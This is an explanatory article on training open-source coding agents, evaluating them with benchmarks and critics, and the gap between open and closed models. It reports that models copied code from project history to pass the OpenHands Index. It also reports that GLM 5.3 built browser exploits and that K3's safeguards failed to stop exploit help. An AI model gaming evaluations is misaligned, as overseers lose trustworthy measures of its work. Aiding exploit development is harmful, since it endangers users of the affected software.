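Hybrid-Gym scored 32.4% on Verified and SWE-Gym scored 20.6%, but the comparison is unfair because Hybrid-Gym has more trajectories (4,470 to 491) and they come from newer teacher models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Qwen3-235B). SWE-smith, with about as many trajectories as Hybrid-Gym, scored higher than both. Training on issues still seems to work better if the goal is to fix issues.

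Xie and colleagues also trained the 7B model separately on about 500 trajectories of each task, which equalised the amount of data, though the trajectories still came from different teachers. The model scored 1.8% on Verified before training, 12.8% after training on finding functions, and 10.6% after training on SWE-Gym's issues. The other three tasks gave scores between 6.4% and 9.6%. Practice at finding and marking code, without repairing any, can therefore produce most or all of the improvement that SWE-Gym did. This fits the earlier evidence that SWE-Gym mainly taught its models how to organise their work in OpenHands.

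Training on Hybrid-Gym seems to have taught the larger model to find the right file and avoid loops better than training on SWE-Gym did. It edited the right file in 75.4% of tasks after Hybrid-Gym, compared with 57.8% after SWE-Gym, and got stuck in loops in 1.8% of attempts, compared with 23.8%.

Experiments on 50 easier SWE-bench tasks showed that the transfer is fragile. When the model had to state its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file, most of the benefit disappeared. Training on self-contained programming problems didn't help much either, even inside a dummy repository. Training on even successful attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini made the student worse, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its commands in separate turns, and the student learned to think without ever acting. Joining the turns fixed the problem.

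The same experiments show the effect of repository variety more clearly than the SWE-Gym team could. A model trained on 500 trajectories from 500 repositories did better than one trained on 500 trajectories from seven. Using the 12 repositories from SWE-bench itself brought no advantage.

### From passing tests to code that survives

In ordinary use, no hidden tests show whether an agent succeeded. Wang and colleagues therefore collected about 38,000 real conversations with OpenHands and divided them into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to when the agent declares the job finished. They used two signs of success: whether the project accepted the pull request containing the work, and code survival, which is the fraction of the lines written in a segment that remain in the final merged change.

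Only 4% of the segments had a survival score, and only 6% had a known pull request result. To make use of the rest, the team had o3 mark each segment for 24 features, which they call rubrics, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little or frustrating the user. They then trained a small critic, based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, to predict both the rubrics and success.

They measured the critics by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect critic scores 1. The last column shows how often the critic picked a correct patch from eight attempts, on SWE-bench tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

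| What the critic learned to predict | AUC on real use | Best@8 on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, from SWE-Gym only | 0.45 (survival), 0.48 (merge) | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival as a fraction, and rubrics | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Survival of at least half the code, and rubrics | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival of all the code, and rubrics | 0.69 | 73.8% |
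| (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Critics trained only on SWE-Gym were no better than guessing on real use. That is strong evidence against relying on benchmark data alone, though it comes from one small model and one company's users. The best of several critic variants scored 0.69, which is useful but modest, since that critic still ranks the failure above the success in 31 of 100 pairs. Two others that used both survival and rubrics scored 0.51 and 0.54. The merge and survival scores aren't directly comparable, because each critic had to predict a different outcome.

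More surprisingly, the SWE-Gym critic was 12 points worse than random choice on SWE-bench itself, where the 2025 critic had apparently helped. The newer critic was an eighth of the size, had no tests to discard bad patches first, and had to compare attempts by two different models. With four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, it beat random choice by 3.9 points, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it was 8.8 points worse than random choice. The best critic beat random choice for both models.

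The best critic beat random choice by 15.9 points on the 148 tasks with mixed results, but by just under five points across all 500. The team also let the system stop at the first attempt that scored above a threshold, which cut the average number of attempts from eight to 1.35 and gave a reported gain of 17.7 points. That gain is hard to interpret, because the SWE-Gym critic also gained 12.9 points on this measure despite being worse than random at choosing among eight attempts. OpenHands has built the critic into its tools, as its *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains, and its documentation labels the command-line version "highly experimental".

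Code survival can also replace the tests in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took a newer Qwen model that resolved 46.6% of Verified and trained it on 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full. Its score rose to 50.4%, a gain of 19 tasks. Training on the same number of segments chosen by the critic gave 47.8%, and training on random segments gave 46.2%, both too close to the starting score to show a clear effect. The team tested these models only on SWE-bench, so it is unknown whether training on real use makes an agent better at the other work users request.

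## Why does Neubig want open models to catch up, and have they?

In a December 2024 talk, transcribed in Latent Space's *2024 in Agents*, Neubig said powerful agents should be affordable, should not be opaque or limited to a certain set of people, and should not widen the differences in power between people. He called open source one way to achieve this and low prices another, citing Duolingo, a language-learning app whose paying American users fund free lessons in South America. He ended by asking the people in the room who trained models to train some for coding agents "and make them cheap".

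At the time of the same talk, Claude was well ahead of every other model his team had tried in OpenHands. The best open model in those tests was Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters. He reluctantly predicted that prices would fall, smaller models would become competitive as agents, and other models would catch up with Claude "pretty soon". He also bet that there would be much better agent models within six months.

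In April 2025, shortly after his company released OpenHands LM, Neubig gave openness, cost and customization as reasons to train a model. When he said that open source would not fall behind, he meant agent frameworks such as OpenHands, "not necessarily the underlying foundation models".

The claim about frameworks has held up well. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is a leaderboard for which the company runs all the models itself. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, an open scaffold whose only tool is a command line. It resolved 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, though at about a third of the cost. GPT-5.5 also did better in the open scaffold (82.6%) than in OpenAI's Codex (76.4%).

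### Small models

Small models nearly met Neubig's six-month schedule. Devstral, with 24 billion parameters, scored 46.8% on Verified in May 2025, not far below the 53% that the Claude-based OpenHands agent had scored when he spoke. SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model reached 40.2% at about the same time. By then, however, a newer Claude-based OpenHands agent resolved 60.6% in a single attempt.

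SERA, a coding agent from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how cheap this kind of training has become. Dettmers, one of its makers, writes that the project began with 32 GPUs and five researchers. The team lacked the resources to build and run tests for thousands of tasks. Instead, it picked a random function in a working codebase and told a teacher model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it. Usually there was no such bug, but the teacher found something to improve, such as a missing check or inaccurate documentation. The team then had a model write an issue based on the teacher's patch, and had the teacher produce a second patch from the issue alone. It used the overlap between the two patches, instead of tests, to decide what to train on.

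Generating 7,000 trajectories this way took 19 GPU-days, which is less than a day on 32 GPUs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them matched its teacher, the open-weight GLM 4.5-Air. Dettmers reports that with enough data from a private codebase, the student can outperform the teacher, which wasn't trained on that code. This is good evidence that customization is a reason to train a model. Dettmers concedes that a model of this size won't reach frontier performance, and that SERA often tries to submit a patch after a few rounds whether or not the user is ready.

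The biggest gains in small models came from large companies. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which Amplifying lists as a self-hostable model with 27 billion parameters, resolved 86.0% of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's runs. OpenHands LM, a larger model, scored 37.2% in March 2025. Qwen also beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the same scaffold, and it did well on unfamiliar tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026), the web-framework project, tested 17 models on 21 tasks of its own, with 63 runs per model. Qwen succeeded in 76% of its runs, compared with 70% for Sonnet 5 and 92% for the two leaders, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Neubig was right that smaller models would become competitive, though his prediction was somewhat early.

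A small model isn't always cheap to run. In Vals AI's runs, Qwen used about two million tokens per task, so it cost $1.08, almost as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.15. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 93.0% at four cents a task. Someone who only wants an affordable agent might do better with a closed model, though they would give up openness and customization.

### The July 2026 comparison

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap* compares it with its closed rivals. OpenHands sells a product that works with any model, so it benefits if customers believe they can switch.

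K3 resolved 93.4% of Verified and Claude Fable 5 resolved 95.0%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500. Both scores came from Vals AI's leaderboard and match it. The OpenHands team also wrote that K3 was ahead of every closed model except Fable 5, but in the team's own table GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than K3, at 96.2%.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the best open model in the comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 62.1%, against 80.0% for Fable 5. Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, according to Scale Labs, which maintains it. The public part uses only code under strong copyleft licences, in the hope that these will deter companies from training on it.

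The Pro scores are less reliable than the Verified ones. OpenHands took the Pro scores from an aggregator site and from a comparison by Thinking Machines, which makes a competing open model. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists the same two scores, but it is also an aggregator, and there is no sign that the same tester ran both models in the same scaffold.

Even if the scores are accurate, the 18-point gap is weak evidence about K3, which had no Pro score yet. GLM-5.2 was already 12 points behind Fable 5 on Verified. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 64.6% on Pro, so most of the gap reflects Fable 5's lead over both open and closed models.

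By September, Verified could no longer separate the best models. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4%, and GLM 5.3 scored 95.4%. The first two differ by three tasks. DeepSeek's model cost $0.10 per task, compared with $1.29 for Opus 5. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

### Broader and harder tests

Neubig's company maintains a broader test, the OpenHands Index, which averages scores for fixing issues, building applications, frontend work, writing tests and gathering information. In its snapshot of 2 June 2026, before K3, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 71.9 and the best open model, GLM-5.1, had 58.2. The gap between them was about 14 points, compared with 12 on Verified, so GLM-5.1 was only slightly further behind on the wider range of work than on fixing issues. It scored almost the same as GPT-5.2-Codex, which came out less than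 four months earlier.

The results vary a good deal by category, however. In *The OpenHands Index*, Michelini and Neubig report that Claude and GPT models were clearly best at long jobs such as building an application from scratch, and that Claude was far ahead at software testing. GLM-5.1 came close to the top in frontend work, where open models had struggled before.

Closed models lead by more on two company-run tests with harder tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) ranks models by what it calls tasteful solves. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first, more than four points ahead of every other model, open or closed. On Revelo's *Code Index*, Opus 5 scored 45.6%, the newer GPT-6 Astra 43.3%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 37.2%. The table compares models on three of the tests, in percentages.

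| Model | Weights | Verified (Vals AI) | Rails tasks | Revelo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 97.0 | 92 | 45.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 95.0 | 90 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 96.2 | 84 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 88.6 | 79 | 33.9 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 93.4 | 90 | 33.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | open | 95.4 | 79 | – |

Kimi K3 did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on all three, seven weeks after Opus 4.8 came out. But Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5 by then, and K3 is nearly seven points behind it on Revelo's tasks. The gap on Verified is small partly because top scores there are already close to the maximum.

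### Closed teachers

One objection to Neubig's case is that open agents get much of their ability from closed models. SWE-Gym's training trajectories came from GPT-4o and Claude. If open models can only imitate closed ones, they will always lag behind, and a closed developer could slow their progress by restricting access to its models.

Some evidence suggests that this also applies to the largest open models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judges K3 to be "somewhat distilled", meaning that its makers trained it partly on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is one reason K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at other work.

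The usual reply is that open models can now be the teachers. GLM 4.5-Air taught SERA, and an open Qwen model taught Nebius' later agent. This removes the direct dependence on a closed service, but an indirect one may remain, because the open teachers may have learned from closed models. That hardly matters to a user who wants an affordable agent today, but it matters more for whether open models could keep improving without closed ones.

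### Who can run the largest models

The SWE-Gym team was a handful of academics and engineers, whereas well-funded companies built the models that came closest to the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the market value of one such company, Z.ai, at $65 billion in July 2026. These companies' progress is weak evidence about whether a university group could do the same with a better dataset.

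Few people can host the results, either. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for K3. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 1.4 TB, so it would need 59 of the 24 GB gaming cards that OpenHands LM was supposed to run on. The OpenHands team warns that running your own model usually costs more than paying for a closed one unless you use it heavily.

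But users don't have to host a model themselves to benefit from its open weights. Any company with the hardware can offer it, and competition between hosts keeps prices down. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these hosts, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service in March. In an interview for TFiR's *Which LLM Wins at Real Coding?*, Neubig called the open-weight MiniMax roughly comparable to Claude Sonnet at about a tenth of the price.

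That serves his aim of making models affordable better than his aim of spreading power. A small business can rent K3 cheaply, but it still depends on somebody else's data centre. To run a model on its own hardware, the business would need something closer to Qwen 3.8 27B.

### Benchmarks and everyday work

Neubig distinguishes benchmark scores from everyday usefulness. In the December 2024 talk, he estimated that an agent completed 30 to 40% of the tasks he gave it on his own repositories without help, when OpenHands scored 53% on SWE-bench Verified. He thought the main reason for the gap was that models had seen the benchmark's projects, and sometimes the specific issues, during training. He estimated that with his feedback, the agent could finish 80 to 90% of his tasks without him opening a code editor.

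Code can also pass the tests without being acceptable. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR paid the projects' maintainers to review patches by five AI models, along with the original human fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that pass the tests.

All five of those models were closed, though, and the agent behind Neubig's estimate ran on Claude. The objection counts against open models only if benchmarks overstate their ability to do real work more than they do for closed models.

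Public benchmarks may well make open models look better than they are, though none of the evidence comes from a controlled comparison. GLM 5.3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by almost seven points on Verified but only matched it on the Rails tasks. K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on a set of benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products but largely to the limits of benchmarks, since developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the public ones. Mowshowitz also thinks K3 is probably better on benchmarks than in practice.

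In February 2026, Neubig (2026) reported in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that some models tested on the Index were copying code from a project's history when they were supposed to write it from scratch. An outside collaboration had helped to find this vulnerability. After the team fixed it, several models' scores fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Neubig told TFiR that the Index is "just meant to be a first pass" and that what counts is whether a model works in deployment.

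### Does the gap keep reopening?

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They distinguish three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time open models need to catch up halves with each new era.

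The halving depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 for the agent era because of its reliability, although GPT-5.2 did better on their own benchmarks. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so starting from that model would make the improvement on the reasoning era about 30%. Three eras are also very few to draw a trend from.

The gap between open models and the best model now on sale has not been shrinking, though that is a different measure from whether they match the first model of an era. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and says the four-month gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by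 eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Mowshowitz's median guess for K3 is six months.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls this an equilibrium of "perpetual catch-up" and warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities lag behind. Michelini and Neubig see a similar pattern in the Index, with Claude consistently a few months ahead of the trend. So open models have repeatedly caught up with earlier closed models. A delay of a few months matters little to someone who wants an affordable assistant, but it could matter a great deal to a company whose competitors have the newer model.

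### Misuse

Neubig has said little in public about the misuse of open agents. In the talk, he presented restricted access as the danger and called for more open models without discussing what attackers might do with them. In the SWE-Gym paper's brief impact statement, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that people could use similar techniques to automate the writing of malicious code, and they encourage further work on responsible deployment.

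The risk was fairly remote for an agent that resolved 20.6% of Verified, but it no longer is. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes found K3 well behind the frontier. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, according to The Decoder.

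Better safeguards would offer limited protection because users can remove them from a model they have downloaded, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. The British institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. Defenders with access to the newest closed models therefore have some months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can exploit them with an equally capable open model.
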